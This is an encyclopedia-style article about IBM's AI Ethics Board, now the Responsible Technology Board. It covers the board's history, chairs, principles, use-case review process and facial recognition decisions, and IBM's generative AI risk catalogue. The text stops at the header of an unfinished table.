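# The IBM AI Ethics Board (now the Responsible Technology Board)

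## How the Board was set up and who runs it

The IBM AI Ethics Board, since renamed the Responsible Technology Board, is an internal committee of the technology company IBM. Leaders from across the company sit on it. They review proposed uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that might raise ethical problems, make company policy on AI, and sponsor research, training and policy advocacy on the subject. The board also covers other emerging technologies, such as quantum computing. According to IBM, its co-chairs are Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi.

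The Board can refuse work as well as advise on it. According to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), it declined a client's request for customised facial recognition early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021, Dobrin and Montgomery, then IBM's chief AI officer and chief privacy officer, wrote that the Board had "centralized governance and decision-making authority". The more senior Policy Advisory Committee oversees the Board.

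### From research group to governing body

The Board began with Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist. She had spent 22 years in academia and was a tenured professor at the University of Padua when she took a year's leave at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute. In IBM's company profile *Francesca Rossi*, she credits her conversations there with scholars in the arts and humanities for turning her towards ethical questions about AI. IBM hired her in 2015 to work on those questions. Green and Lim (2021) report in *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible, ethical AI* that she brought together 40 colleagues to explore the topic. Green worked at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University and Lim at the World Economic Forum, and their organisations had just published a joint case study of IBM.

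Green and Lim credit this group with the paper in which IBM first promised an ethics board. But the paper, *Learning to trust artificial intelligence systems* (September 2016), names only one author, Guruduth Banavar, who was chief science officer for "cognitive computing", IBM's preferred term for AI then. Banavar listed five commitments: an internal "Cognitive Ethics Board" to "discuss, advise and guide" the development and deployment of AI, a company-wide ethics curriculum, a research programme, participation in outside initiatives, and regular meetings with academics, policymakers and civil-society groups. He also recommended that product managers get an ethics advisor's assessment before development began, and that companies test products in the field for ethical problems before releasing them widely.

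IBM published a first statement of principles, *Transparency and Trust in the Cognitive Era* (2017), on its THINK Blog early that year. The statement committed IBM to making clear when and for what purposes it was applying AI, and the company repeated that commitment almost word for word in its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency. According to IBM, the Board then "received its mandate in 2019". An IBM article (2024) on the women who led the work gives the same year for when Rossi and Christina Montgomery, the chief privacy officer, became co-chairs.

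Reuters instead reported that IBM, like Google, set up its ethics committee in 2018. Jesus Mantas, a Board member and a managing partner in IBM's consulting business, told IBM that the Board had given direction "since our work with the World Economic Forum in 2018".

A change in the wording of the original promise may explain the gap. Banavar's 2016 text gave the future board three advisory tasks, and a fourth had appeared by the time of the 2021 case study. Ganapini's (2021) summary of that study, *Responsible Use of Technology*, quotes the commitment as "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" and dates the two co-chairs to 2019. Ganapini disclosed that she was working with a research team led by Rossi. Most likely, an advisory committee existed by 2018, and IBM gave it decision-making power and two co-chairs in 2019. This is an inference, because no one at IBM describes it this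 way in these accounts.

Two accounts differ on who created the Board. IBM's profile of Rossi credits her with forming it. In the interview *The Six Five Insider with Christina Montgomery* (Futurum Group, 2024), Montgomery described her job, when she took it over, as building an ethics board and the operating processes around the 2018 principles. Rossi could well have started the group that Montgomery later turned into a working part of the company, which would reconcile the two accounts.

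### Membership and oversight

In 2021 the Board had about 20 members, whom Reuters described as department leaders. Montgomery said three years later that every business unit had a representative. IBM has not published a full list in its main account of the Board, a five-year report from November 2024, but the members whom IBM (2024) quotes there give a fair idea of the mix:

- Ritika Gunnar, general manager of product management for data and AI software
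- Roslyn Docktor, from technology and science policy
- Christina Shim, chief sustainability officer
- Kitty Chaney Reed, chief leadership, culture and inclusion officer
- Justina Nixon-Saintil, chief impact officer
- Kush Varshney, a senior researcher with the rank of IBM Fellow

All the Board's members are IBM employees. The case for insiders is mostly practical, since they can read confidential client proposals, know what a product does, and can carry a decision back to the people who have to follow it. Jon Lester, a vice president for technology in human resources, had presented his department's AI projects to the Board several times before he joined it in 2024, so he already knew what it was like to answer its questions.

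The main objection to the Board is that its members are too close to the work they oversee. John Thomas, another member, led the teams that build AI systems for clients. He described the Board's primary role as overseeing those systems, so he helped oversee work that his own teams sold and delivered. Rights activists told Reuters that companies should not make such decisions alone, because their ethics committees cannot be truly independent. Adding outsiders would reduce this problem, but they would need access to confidential client information and would have no authority over any department.

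IBM also had to choose between senior managers and specialists. It put department leaders on its single Board, and they can commit their departments in a way that a human-rights specialist cannot. Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, by contrast, was a group of specialists in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering, according to Reuters. Google had two bodies. Its cloud unit had a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, while a company-wide council of more than a dozen top executives and engineers ruled on broader matters. Microsoft's panel debated a voice-imitation product for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith, before approving it with restrictions. Reuters' account does not show that the panel's make-up caused the delay, but the case illustrates that specialists may have to turn to an executive for hard decisions.

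Many managers are responsible for sales or delivery targets that refusing a proposal would hurt, and few can judge technical claims about bias or security without help. IBM addresses the lack of expertise, but not the conflict with targets, by having other employees support the Board. Its working groups include staff from across the business, an AI Ethics Project Office supports them, and employee groups formed around a shared background or interest comment on the Board's positions. Trained employees called Focal Points assess proposals first, and an Advocacy Network of volunteers promotes the principles among colleagues. Green and Lim considered some arrangement like this unavoidable, since no central board could oversee more than 345,000 employees in over 175 countries.

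The Policy Advisory Committee, which IBM describes as a group of its most senior leaders, oversees the Board. A refusal that costs IBM money carries more weight when the company's top leaders support it, but this arrangement also gives the final say on the Board's work to the executives responsible for IBM's profits. In its five-year report, IBM does not name the committee's members or explain when they would overrule the Board.

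### The two chairs

From 2019 to 2025, a researcher and a lawyer co-chaired the Board. Montgomery, the lawyer, had joined IBM as an attorney in 1994. According to the business magazine Worth, she later managed the law department's strategic projects and hiring, and served for more than four years as secretary to IBM's board of directors. She therefore knew how the company made decisions, and as head of privacy she already ran a compliance program covering every business unit. IBM later extended that program to AI.

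Other companies had similar ideas. In 2023 the International Association of Privacy Professionals, the professional body for privacy officers like Montgomery, sought to make the internal oversight of AI its members' job. Tech Brew's *Big Tech execs to advise on ‘upskilling’ for AI governance* (2023) reported that the association had recruited privacy executives from Microsoft and IBM, among others, to an advisory board. Privacy officers are well suited to the work because they are used to reviewing products before release, and much of the harm that AI can do involves personal data. The risk is that a lawyer who chairs an AI ethics board will treat a project as acceptable once it is legal.

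In an interview with Baram (2021), *How IBM is preparing for a new era of A.I. ethics*, Rossi said that a company should not do something that regulation allows if it would damage its clients' trust. This standard is higher than compliance but still commercial, because it depends on the trust of paying clients. As a researcher in the chair, Rossi also brings technical judgment and a strong reputation outside the company. The World Economic Forum lists among her posts the presidencies of two leading AI bodies, the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and a seat on the European Commission's expert group on AI. She also led IBM's part in founding the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profits.

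Rossi can shape the Board's reasoning and speak for IBM in public, but as a researcher she does not run the products, the legal clearance or the compliance system. She works in IBM Research and influences particular projects through the Board, which she co-chairs. Montgomery told Futurum Group that her own team gave business units the information they needed to comply with regulation. The same team helped to clear the data for IBM's foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. That clearance allowed IBM to promise customers protection against copyright claims. Montgomery's office also led IBM's joint technology-ethics laboratory with the University of Notre Dame. The business units are largely responsible for compliance, and the Policy Advisory Committee ranks above both chairs.

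Montgomery's time as co-chair with Rossi ended in 2025. On 13 May, Bloomberg Law's *GM Hires IBM's Top AI Governance Lawyer as Ex-Law Head Exits* (2025) reported that General Motors had hired Montgomery as its chief privacy and trust officer. An IBM spokesman confirmed she was leaving but would not discuss whether the company planned to replace her. By July 2026, IBM was listing Betsy Greytok as Rossi's co-chair. IBM has not given a date for Greytok's appointment, but if she directly succeeded Montgomery, it must have been between May 2025 and July 2026.

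Greytok had already spoken for IBM at a 2021 conference on data ethics, where she recommended looking at a technology from every angle and inviting others to find what its makers had missed. The organisers' page, DataEthics4All's *Creating a Culture of Good Tech Ethics* (2021), also quotes her advice to include "the voices of the many and not the few". IBM's current page gives her no title beyond co-chair, so it is unclear from that page whether the Board is still chaired jointly by someone from law and someone from research. On the same page, she and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which let the driver go faster.

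The Board's name changed in the same period, between November 2024, when an IBM report still called it the "AI Ethics Board", and February 2026, by which time IBM's website had the new name. Bloomberg Law used the old name in May 2025, which is weak evidence that the change came in the second half of that span. IBM was already using the phrase "responsible technology" in the name of the office that published the 2024 report, the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The Board's work also already extended beyond AI. In 2021 it was discussing implants and wearable devices that connect computers to the brain, and its stated mission in 2024 covered AI "and other technologies". The new name reflects that wider scope better. It also drops the word "ethics", as does Rossi's new title. She used to be AI Ethics Global Leader, and The Female Quotient's *Francesca Rossi* describes her as Global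 Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance.

The Board's mission statement has also changed slightly. In 2024 its mission was to provide "governance and decision-making". On the current framework page, its mission is to provide governance, standards and the practical application of principles, and to help IBM's teams act with confidence and speed. IBM still describes the renamed Board on another page as overseeing decisions on the development, deployment and use of AI, so the change does not amount to a loss of power.

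### Principles and pillars, old and new

The Board judges projects against IBM's principles, which are general commitments about technology, and its pillars, which are properties that an AI system ought to have. IBM has rewritten both. The table below compares the three principles that IBM published in 2018 with those on its framework page in 2026.

| 2018 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of AI is to augment human intelligence | The purpose of technology is to augment human capabilities | Extends to all technology; the 2018 explanation that AI should "augment – not replace" human intelligence is gone |
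| Data and insights belong to their creator | Technology should be based on responsible data governance | Responsible collection, sharing and use take the place of ownership |
| New technology, including AI systems, must be transparent and explainable | Technology should be open and transparent | "Must" becomes "should"; openness to outside feedback is new; explainability moves to a pillar |

The five pillars were in place by 2021, when Ganapini summarised what each one required. There are now four.

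| Pillar in 2021 | What it required | In the 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | Reasons available for decisions that involve AI | Part of Transparency, which asks for explanations |
| Transparency | Documentation of the key aspects of a model | Transparency, with notice to users that they are dealing with AI |
| Fairness | Detection of bias, to avoid discrimination | Fairness and Human Value Alignment, which also covers hateful content and harmful actions |
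| Robustness | Defence against adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model fail | Robustness, which also covers accuracy and unpredictable behaviour by other AI systems |
| Privacy | Collection of necessary data only, with controls for consumers | Privacy, which also covers AI outputs and copyright; the limit to necessary data does not appear |

Most of the additions suit systems that write text or carry out tasks, which businesses rarely used when IBM settled on the first five. A model that scores loan applications, for example, can be unfair but can't produce abusive text. Merging explainability into transparency loses little, because transparency still includes the duty to provide explanations.

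IBM has also added three "impact dimensions": human agency, societal wellbeing and environmental sustainability. In 2021, Rossi told Baram that matters outside the five pillars were important too, and mentioned accountability, human agency, and AI's effects on the workforce and wider society. Of these, only agency and society now have their own headings, although the first principle touches on work in a reference to people taking on more valuable tasks.

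The principle on data changed the most. Under the 2018 version, clients owned their data and the insights that IBM's AI drew from it. They did not have to give up those rights to use IBM's services, and IBM would use their data only with their agreement and for the purposes written into the contract. In 2024 Montgomery told Futurum Group that IBM did not train its AI on a client's data unless the client asked. The 2026 principle does not mention ownership. By most definitions, a company could collect, share and use data responsibly while keeping the resulting insights for itself.

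However, IBM has not withdrawn the old promise. In May 2026 its policy site still carried a lightly revised version of the 2018 principles, which stated that data and insights belong to their creators and that IBM would not use client data without agreement. A client can point to the policy site and, more usefully, to its own contract. The Board works under the newer framework, in which IBM describes governance as how it puts the new principles, pillars and impact dimensions into action. A reviewer who consulted only that framework would find a duty to handle data responsibly but no rule on who owns the data.

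## How a proposed use of AI is reviewed

IBM calls its review procedure the Tech Ethics Use Case Assessment. Reviewers assess one use case at a time, meaning one application of a technology for a particular user and purpose. The purpose matters because the same face-matching software can unlock a phone for its owner or pick a stranger out of a crowd. In IEEE Spectrum's *How to Avoid Ethical Red Flags in Your AI Projects* (2025), Rossi said that IBM considers how a system is deployed as well as properties such as fairness and privacy, because deployment "can either respect human dignity and agency or undermine it".

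### From proposal to decision

A review usually begins when a team wants to deliver something to a client. Rossi described the steps in the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Can You Code Gut Feeling?* (2022). The team has to talk to its business unit's Focal Point, whom Rossi called the "first filter". If the Focal Point sees enough risk, the whole Board discusses the proposal. IBM's internal projects can also go to the Board. Lester, the human-resources executive who presented several of them, told IBM that the Board's advice helped ensure that people would keep making the decisions about employees.

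It is not quite clear whether every proposal goes through this process. Rossi's 2022 account suggests that every team must see its Focal Point. But Reed (2024) writes in *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, a summary of a case study by the research firm Gartner, that the Focal Point starts an assessment if an ethical issue has come up. Rossi told IEEE Spectrum both that IBM assesses the risks of each use case and that its internal review is for those that raise "ethical red flags". Most likely, IBM expects every team to talk to its Focal Point, and that conversation largely determines which proposals go further.

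The Focal Point can clear a low-risk case alone. A higher-risk case needs a formal risk assessment and goes to the Board. IBM has not published how it distinguishes the two. On the podcast Smart Talks with IBM, Montgomery contrasted AI that recommends a film with AI that diagnoses cancer. She was discussing how strictly the law should treat them, but her examples give an idea of the two extremes of risk.

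The Board can approve a use as it stands, approve it with guardrails, or decline it. A guardrail is a condition on an approved use, such as a contract term, a technical limit or a restriction on who may buy. Rossi's example was a usage restriction in the client's contract. Microsoft placed conditions of this kind on its voice-imitation product. Reuters reported that Microsoft required proof that the person whose voice the software copied had consented, and that a team including staff trained in its AI policy had to approve purchases.

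According to Rossi, the Board refuses a proposal when the technology or its use is not good, or when the client's values do not fit IBM's. An IBM representative had earlier told Il Sole 24 Ore (2020) that the company does not accept contracts that fail its principles. Rossi recalled that the Board was at first mainly for discussion, and that IBM later restructured it to give it more power to decide. She did not date the change, but her account is consistent with an advisory committee gaining authority in 2019.

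### What the reviewers ask

Gartner published its case study in September 2023. As Reed reports it, the guidelines for evaluating a use case include four tests:

- Properties and intended use: what the system is for, who the end user is, whether it could cause harm, and whether it violates anyone's rights.
- Legal compliance: whether IBM or the client will handle data safely and follow privacy law and the rules of the industry.
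- Earlier decisions: what the Board concluded about uses it has already reviewed, and whether the proposal is on a list of uses that need its approval.
- Fit with the principles: whether the use meets the requirements of the five pillars that IBM had at the time.

According to IBM's five-year report, reviewers also consider what type of data was used to develop the technology, where and by whom it will be used, and whether someone could put it to a harmful secondary use that IBM did not intend. The last question is the hardest to answer from a sales proposal, because it concerns what the client or somebody else might do later.

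The list of uses that need Board approval is a check on the Focal Points, who should not be able to clear a listed use, however harmless it looks. Neither Reed nor IBM names any of the listed uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether they include, for example, software that screens job applicants. The precision of IBM's wording would also matter, since a team in a hurry could describe a listed use in other terms.

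### Why the Board does not review everything

In 2021 IBM had roughly 17,000 employees for each member of the Board. If one employee in a thousand had proposed a new use of AI that year, the Board would have had 345 proposals to review, nearly seven a week, and its members also had departments to run. According to IBM's *Data and Policies*, its wholly owned businesses had 264,300 employees in 2025. That is fewer than in 2021 but still far too many for one committee to follow.

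Focal Points handle most of this workload. They know their unit's products and clients, and they can ask for a change while a design is still easy to alter. Gartner credited them with helping low-risk projects finish faster and with improving how cases are prepared for the Board, although Reed gives no figures for either. Focal Points have the same conflict of interest as the Board's members, since they may have to delay a colleague's sale. IBM's five-year report does not give the number of Focal Points or explain whether anyone outside the unit checks the cases they clear.

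Two other groups help without deciding cases. Advocacy Network volunteers work in ordinary teams, so they may notice a problem before anyone contacts the Focal Point. The AI Ethics Project Office, which is part of the chief privacy officer's organisation, passes information between the groups, helps to set the Board's agenda, and keeps members up to date on the industry and company strategy. Montgomery and Rossi described both groups in an article for IBM. The project office probably has more influence than its title suggests, because its work on the agenda affects what the Board discusses.

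The Integrated Governance Program is a company-wide compliance system that grew out of Montgomery's privacy program and now also covers data and AI. AI leads in the business units run it. According to IBM's *Accelerating innovation through centralized AI governance*, the program shows all the data and models the company builds and uses in one place. A reviewer should therefore be able to check which data went into a model without relying on the seller's description. IBM has also used the program to test standards for recording where a dataset came from, and reports that these made its data checks more efficient.

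The program includes an AI Baseline, a common set of requirements that IBM draws from regulations and voluntary commitments, with contributions from the Board. Montgomery explained on Smart Talks with IBM that more than 150 comprehensive privacy regulations were in force around the world and AI laws were coming, so IBM preferred a single baseline with few local exceptions. The baseline helps IBM test whether a project complies with the law, but not decide whether it ought to take on a project that is legal.

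Developers can also choose from a catalogue of models and datasets that IBM has already cleared, as IBM's *Four strategic shifts to supercharge value creation with your AI governance program* explains. This saves them time, but a cleared model can still be used badly. If someone used a cleared language model to build a tool that ranks employees for dismissal, a Focal Point would need to review that tool as a new case.

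### Precedents and automation

In April 2026, IBM advertised for someone to manage the Board's operations (*Governance and Enablement Officer*, 2026). The officer manages the "intake funnel" of assessments, organises a monthly meeting of Focal Points, and looks after the Board's charter. The officer also develops guardrails and "precedent-based guidance" for high-risk uses. IBM says this work is meant to speed up review and approval for the business units.

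Precedents can make decisions faster and more consistent. If the Board has approved a customer-service chatbot on condition that it identifies itself as AI, a Focal Point in another country can attach the same condition to a similar chatbot without waiting for a meeting. This works only if Focal Points can find the earlier decision. IBM (2023) told its online community that review results were available to all employees as well as to Focal Points, though Montgomery and Rossi's article on the same case study does not include this.

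Google went further with one of its own refusals. In 2020 a committee in its cloud unit unanimously rejected a financial firm's request for AI to assess borrowers, because a system that learned from past lending could repeat past discrimination. Reuters reported that the committee then ruled out all deals related to creditworthiness until such concerns could be resolved, and told the sales team that research on bias had to advance first. Sellers therefore knew which deals were off limits and what would have to change. IBM has not published its precedents, so their clarity cannot be compared with that of Google's ruling.

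The notice also lists bringing AI automation into the Board's operations among the officer's duties, but doesn't specify which tasks to automate. Using software to sort incoming proposals or find similar past cases would carry little risk if a person checked the results, but using it to decide which cases are low-risk would automate the Focal Point's most important judgment. IBM's watsonx.governance software already includes a questionnaire that identifies the likely risks of a use case. IBM has also announced an AI agent for the Integrated Governance Program that will recommend steps and then act on the user's decision.

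The officer also helps sell the Board's methods by supporting the "commercialization of Board governance". IBM markets a product with automated approval workflows and built-in assessments for responsible technology. Customers who pay for such tools may push IBM to improve them. They will also want quick approvals, as do IBM's own sellers.

IBM does not publish how many proposed uses of AI have been reviewed, changed or refused, although anyone who manages the intake of assessments could count them and record the outcomes. The figures are missing from its five-year report, the Board's current page and the company's 2025 metrics, which cover topics such as work injuries and volunteering. The public therefore has to rely on individual cases, and the clearest is a refusal from early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

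### The request to screen for fevers

The client wanted IBM to adapt facial-recognition technology to detect fevers and face coverings. Montgomery told Reuters that IBM refused because manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, since no one would keep photos for an AI database.

Reuters does not name the client or describe what happened before the request reached the Board. Under the procedure IBM later described, a seller would have taken the request to a Focal Point, who would have had good reason to pass it on. The system would have examined people's faces and inferred something about their health. Those people were not IBM's clients, and many might have had no practical way to refuse. Legal compliance would also have needed attention, because health information and facial images are sensitive data. The Board probably had few earlier decisions to consult, because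 it had received its mandate only the year before.

The Board decided that the client could reach the same goal with less intrusion, a reason that falls under intended use and the privacy principle. The decision did not rest on the technology's accuracy or on the law. One argument for the camera is that a person who takes temperatures at a door stands close to people who may be ill. Reuters does not report whether the Board considered this.

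It is also unclear why the Board did not approve the project with a guardrail. It objected to keeping photos, so it could have required the client to delete them at once. One guess is that the Board doubted IBM could enforce this on a client's premises. Another is that adapting the system required a collection of photos of people in masks, so deleting them would have defeated the purpose.

The decision could be read as a narrow precedent, that IBM should not use facial recognition to look for fevers when a person with a thermometer could take temperatures instead. It could also be read more broadly, to mean that IBM should not collect images of faces for any purpose that a less intrusive method would serve. The broader reading would affect many more clients. The difference became less important for facial recognition after IBM stopped offering its face-recognition service.

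### How a review can go wrong

Every step of the procedure depends on someone's judgment or honesty. Suppose a Focal Point clears a staff-scheduling tool as low-risk without noticing that it can infer illness from patterns of absence. The Board would then never see the tool. IBM could catch the mistake by having someone from another unit recheck a sample of cleared cases, or by asking why one unit refers far fewer proposals than others that do similar work. Otherwise, IBM would probably first learn of it from a complaint.

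A seller can mislead even a careful Focal Point. For example, a proposal might describe cameras that count a shop's visitors, while the draft contract also lets the client recognise people who come back. The seller may not be lying, since people who want a deal tend to describe what the client first asked for. IBM asks about secondary uses to bring out such possibilities, but the seller may be the one who answers. A reviewer who reads only the assessment would miss a mismatch between the use it describes and the use in the contract or the software's settings.

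Circumstances can change after a sound review. IBM acknowledges that even AI with ethical guardrails needs monitoring once it is in use. Montgomery said that watsonx.governance alerts its users when a model becomes biased or drifts away from its objectives, and that her office used it for IBM's own AI. Such alerts may not help when a client changes the model's purpose, for example by deciding whom to dismiss with a tool that predicts which employees need training, because the model might be as accurate as before. The signs of an unassessed change of purpose would be new groups of users, new data sources or an amended contract. IBM may not see any of these if the software runs on the client's own computers.

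Precedents can fail more gradually. The Board might approve a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holiday leave, and a Focal Point might rely on that decision to approve a chatbot that advises on sick leave. Another Focal Point might then cite the sick-leave case to approve one that handles complaints of harassment. Each step looks small, but the Board would not have agreed to the last use. A Focal Point could also stretch a refusal, for example by wrongly citing the fever decision to block a camera that checks for masks without storing images. In IBM's files, this would appear as a series of decisions that all trace back to one old case, with less and less explanation of why the new use resembles it.

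## How the Board sets company-wide rules on facial recognition and generative AI

The Board's refusal to screen for fevers decided only what one client could buy. To turn that decision into a rule for other sellers, someone at IBM had to restate the reason broadly enough to cover other requests and tell staff that it applied to them.

A company can set a rule on a technology by withdrawing a product or by giving guidance on how to use it. Withdrawal is easier to enforce because sales staff cannot sell a product the company no longer offers, but it also ends harmless uses, and its effect depends heavily on how the company defines the product. Guidance allows harmless uses to continue but relies on the judgment of the people who apply it. IBM chose withdrawal for facial recognition in 2020. The Board has written guidance for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

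### What IBM withdrew in 2020

On 8 June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five members of Congress about racial justice. His letter, reprinted in the blog post *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, set IBM's policy on facial recognition. Krishna wrote that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." He added that IBM "firmly opposes and will not condone" the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for "mass surveillance", racial profiling or human rights abuses, or in other ways that conflict with IBM's values and principles.

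The first sentence is about products and covers only IBM's own "general purpose" software. The second is about uses and is much broader, but it commits IBM to a position more than to a course of action. IBM would clearly break it by selling a system for racial profiling, but it is less clear what IBM must do if a customer later misuses an ordinary database.

IBM has used the term "general purpose" without specifically defining it, according to the trade publication Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear*. The term most naturally means software that any customer can buy and apply to any task. If so, IBM could still build custom face-matching software for individual customers. IBM told The Verge that it would also stop developing and researching the technology, Peters reported, but the letter does not include that promise.

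Krishna called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, but did not ask Congress to ban police use of it. He described AI as a powerful tool for law enforcement and encouraged the use of body cameras and data analytics. He also wrote that vendors and users share a duty to test AI for bias and to have the tests audited and reported.

Amazon and Microsoft responded to the same protests with rules about who could buy or use their facial recognition products. Wilding recounts in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that Amazon suspended police use of its face-comparison software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft refused to sell to US police departments until a national law governed the technology. These rules are easier to check than IBM's, because anyone can tell whether a buyer is a police department. But they left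 the products on sale to everyone else, and Microsoft's did not cover police in other countries.

### The Board's part in the decision

The public evidence suggests that the chief executive, rather than the Board, made the decision on facial recognition. Krishna signed the letter and did not mention the Board in it. IBM's five-year report on the Board does not mention facial recognition, which would be an odd omission if the Board had made the decision.

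The best evidence for the Board's influence is the fever-screening request, but Reuters has the timing wrong. It reported that IBM announced the end of its face-recognition service six months after the refusal. Six months before Krishna's letter was December 2019, before the pandemic that prompted the request, so the gap was probably five months at most. The refusal may still have come first, in which case the Board had already considered the intrusiveness of face images when Krishna wrote, and he may have known its conclusions.

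However, Krishna wrote about policing and race, whereas the Board had objected that the client could check for fevers without collecting photos. He was probably responding mainly to the protests. Dropping a product line is also a larger commercial decision than refusing one client, and it would normally need the chief executive's approval whatever the Board recommended.

### The Home Office contracts

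A British government contract tested the letter in practice. Two months after Krishna sent it, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that IBM would help the UK's interior ministry build a data service for police. IBM was to supply the platform and an interface for officers to search police databases. The matching would use the existing Police National Database's biometric algorithm.

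In September 2020 IBM asked the US government to restrict exports of facial recognition to repressive regimes. Shepardson (2020), in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, reported that IBM wanted the controls to focus on "one to many" systems, which compare a face with a whole database to identify someone. A one-to-one system only checks that a person matches a single stored image, such as a passport photo. IBM described one-to-many matching as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance", racial profiling or other abuses.

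On 28 June 2023 IBM signed a much larger contract, for the Home Office Biometrics Matcher Platform. The Home Office (2023) listed a five-year term in its award notice, with an option for three more years, and a value of £65.7 million, later corrected to £54.7 million. The work has five stages. It starts with police fingerprint searches, then moves the fingerprint and face collections used for immigration and passports onto the platform, and ends with "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case".

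Wilding's report on the contract, for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, drew criticism of IBM. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused the company of stepping over "the body and memory of George Floyd" to win the contract. Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, argued that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law and that IBM should therefore stop selling it.

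IBM denied any conflict with its 2020 commitments. Its spokesman Imtiaz Mufti told Wilding that the company no longer offered general purpose facial recognition and that the platform was "not used in mass surveillance". He said the platform helps police and immigration services identify suspects from a database and cannot take in video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd. WRAL TechWire (2023) carried a similar statement that IBM had given to the trade publication ERP Today.

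### Whether the contract broke the rule

The contract probably did not conflict with the sentence about products, because IBM was building and running a system for one customer, and "general purpose" most naturally describes software on sale to all. The face-matching software may also not be IBM's. According to the Home Office's *accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), the ministry chose an algorithm from the company Idemia for its new national police service, Strategic Facial Matching. The evaluation does not name IBM, but in 2023 the Home Office described the third stage of IBM's contract as an "enabler" for a police project of the same name, so Idemia's algorithm may well run on IBM's platform.

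The sentence about uses is harder to apply, because "mass surveillance" has no agreed boundary. Mufti seems to have reserved the term for scanning crowds. His point about video is weaker than it sounds, because a platform that cannot process video can still search for a face that an officer has copied from a video of a crowd. The Home Office says police usually take the images they search from CCTV, phones, doorbell cameras and social media, and compare them with photos taken on arrest. In these searches, unlike in live scanning, someone has to choose each face and a trained operator checks the result.

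That limits the intrusion, but the total can still be large. Police ran more than half a million face searches on the Police National Database between 2018 and 2024, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Home Office tests in 2022 found that the database's algorithm produced more false matches for women than for men. A supplier that provides only the platform does not cause such errors, but officers still receive them through its system.

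IBM's statements from 2020 are the hardest part of the record for it to explain. It agreed to supply a platform for one-to-many matching less than three years after warning against that type of system. It could reply that its export proposal was aimed at repressive regimes, and that Britain is not one. Its statement to The Verge is harder to explain, because one would not expect a company that has stopped developing facial recognition to agree to deploy a face algorithm, even one developed by someone else.

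IBM kept to the narrow wording of the letter but not to what many people understood by it. Fortune (2020) had reported that IBM "has pulled out of the facial recognition game". A rule against one-to-many matching for police would have settled the Home Office case, and IBM already used that category by September 2020. IBM did not tell Wilding whether the Board had reviewed the contract, and its five-year report does not mention the contract.

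There is little sign that the policy has changed since. TechSpot reported that Krishna's post appeared to have been removed from IBM's website in early 2022, but IBM was still relying on the commitment in 2023, so the removal is weak evidence of a reversal. The contract runs until at least June 2028, and the Home Office expects its new police algorithm to be in operation in 2026. The ministry has at least followed Krishna's advice on testing by commissioning the National Physical Laboratory to test Idemia's algorithm and publishing a summary of the results. The laboratory found settings that gave high accuracy without significant differences between demographic groups.

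### From a Board paper to the AI Risk Atlas

The Board's role is much clearer in generative AI because it wrote the guidance. It published *Foundation models* in February 2024. Montgomery and Rossi sponsored the working group behind the paper, and Greytok, who later became co-chair, was a member. The group sorted risks by how familiar they already were from older AI.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
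|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Known from earlier forms of AI | Data poisoning, in which someone plants corrupted examples in the training data |
| Amplified | Known, but made worse by foundation models | Imitating people in video or audio without their consent |
| New | Arises from foundation models and their ability to generate content | Hallucination, in which a model produces false content |

This sorting helps a company decide where to focus. It may already have a control for data poisoning, and can check whether that control still works. It is less likely to have one for prompt injection, a new risk in which someone writes an instruction that makes a model behave in ways its owner did not intend.

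The paper also explains why each risk matters, usually because it could lead to fines, damage to reputation and disruption to the business. This focus suits readers who have to persuade a manager, but the paper gives less attention to the people an AI system might harm. One exception is that the Board lists training on data collected without informed consent as a risk even where the law permits it, which fits Rossi's view that a company should sometimes refuse what regulation allows.

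IBM turned the paper into the AI Risk Atlas, a free online catalogue, in 2024. Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Risk Atlas* that they wanted a shared vocabulary for AI risks, a way to find risks that nobody could yet measure or reduce, and a way to work out which risks matter for a given use. Each entry describes a risk and why it is a concern, gives a public example where there is one, and names related risks in other catalogues. The US standards agency NIST, for example, calls hallucination "confabulation".

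The Atlas had over 60 risks in November 2024. The counts that Bagehorn and colleagues gave in July 2025 add up to 95, of which 22 concern AI agents. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* gives a much higher figure, 556, because it covers all the catalogues that IBM's open-source software loads, including other organisations' catalogues. IBM has also reclassified some risks. The Board's paper treated the exposure of personal information in a model's output as a new risk, but by February 2025 IBM's *AI risk atlas* page listed it as an amplified one.

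*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which presents a rival catalogue for auditors, ranks the Atlas among the most practically serious published frameworks. Its main criticism is that IBM groups risks by where they arise, such as in training data or in output. This suits developers, but regulators group risks by the kind of harm, so a compliance officer has to translate between the two. Eticas has some interest in the Atlas's success because IBM's software includes the Eticas catalogue.

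### From the catalogue to a risk profile

No reviewer can examine 95 risks in depth for every proposal, so the questionnaire in IBM's governance software narrows the list to a risk profile for each use case, and the reviewer chooses guardrails to match. IBM's researchers have also built a version that uses a language model to suggest relevant risks from a description of the use. They still consider human oversight and manual checks essential for compliance.

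Suppose an insurer wants a chatbot that answers customers' questions about their claims. The questions and guardrails below are invented, but the risks come from the Board's paper and the Atlas.

| Question | Answer | Risk | Possible guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
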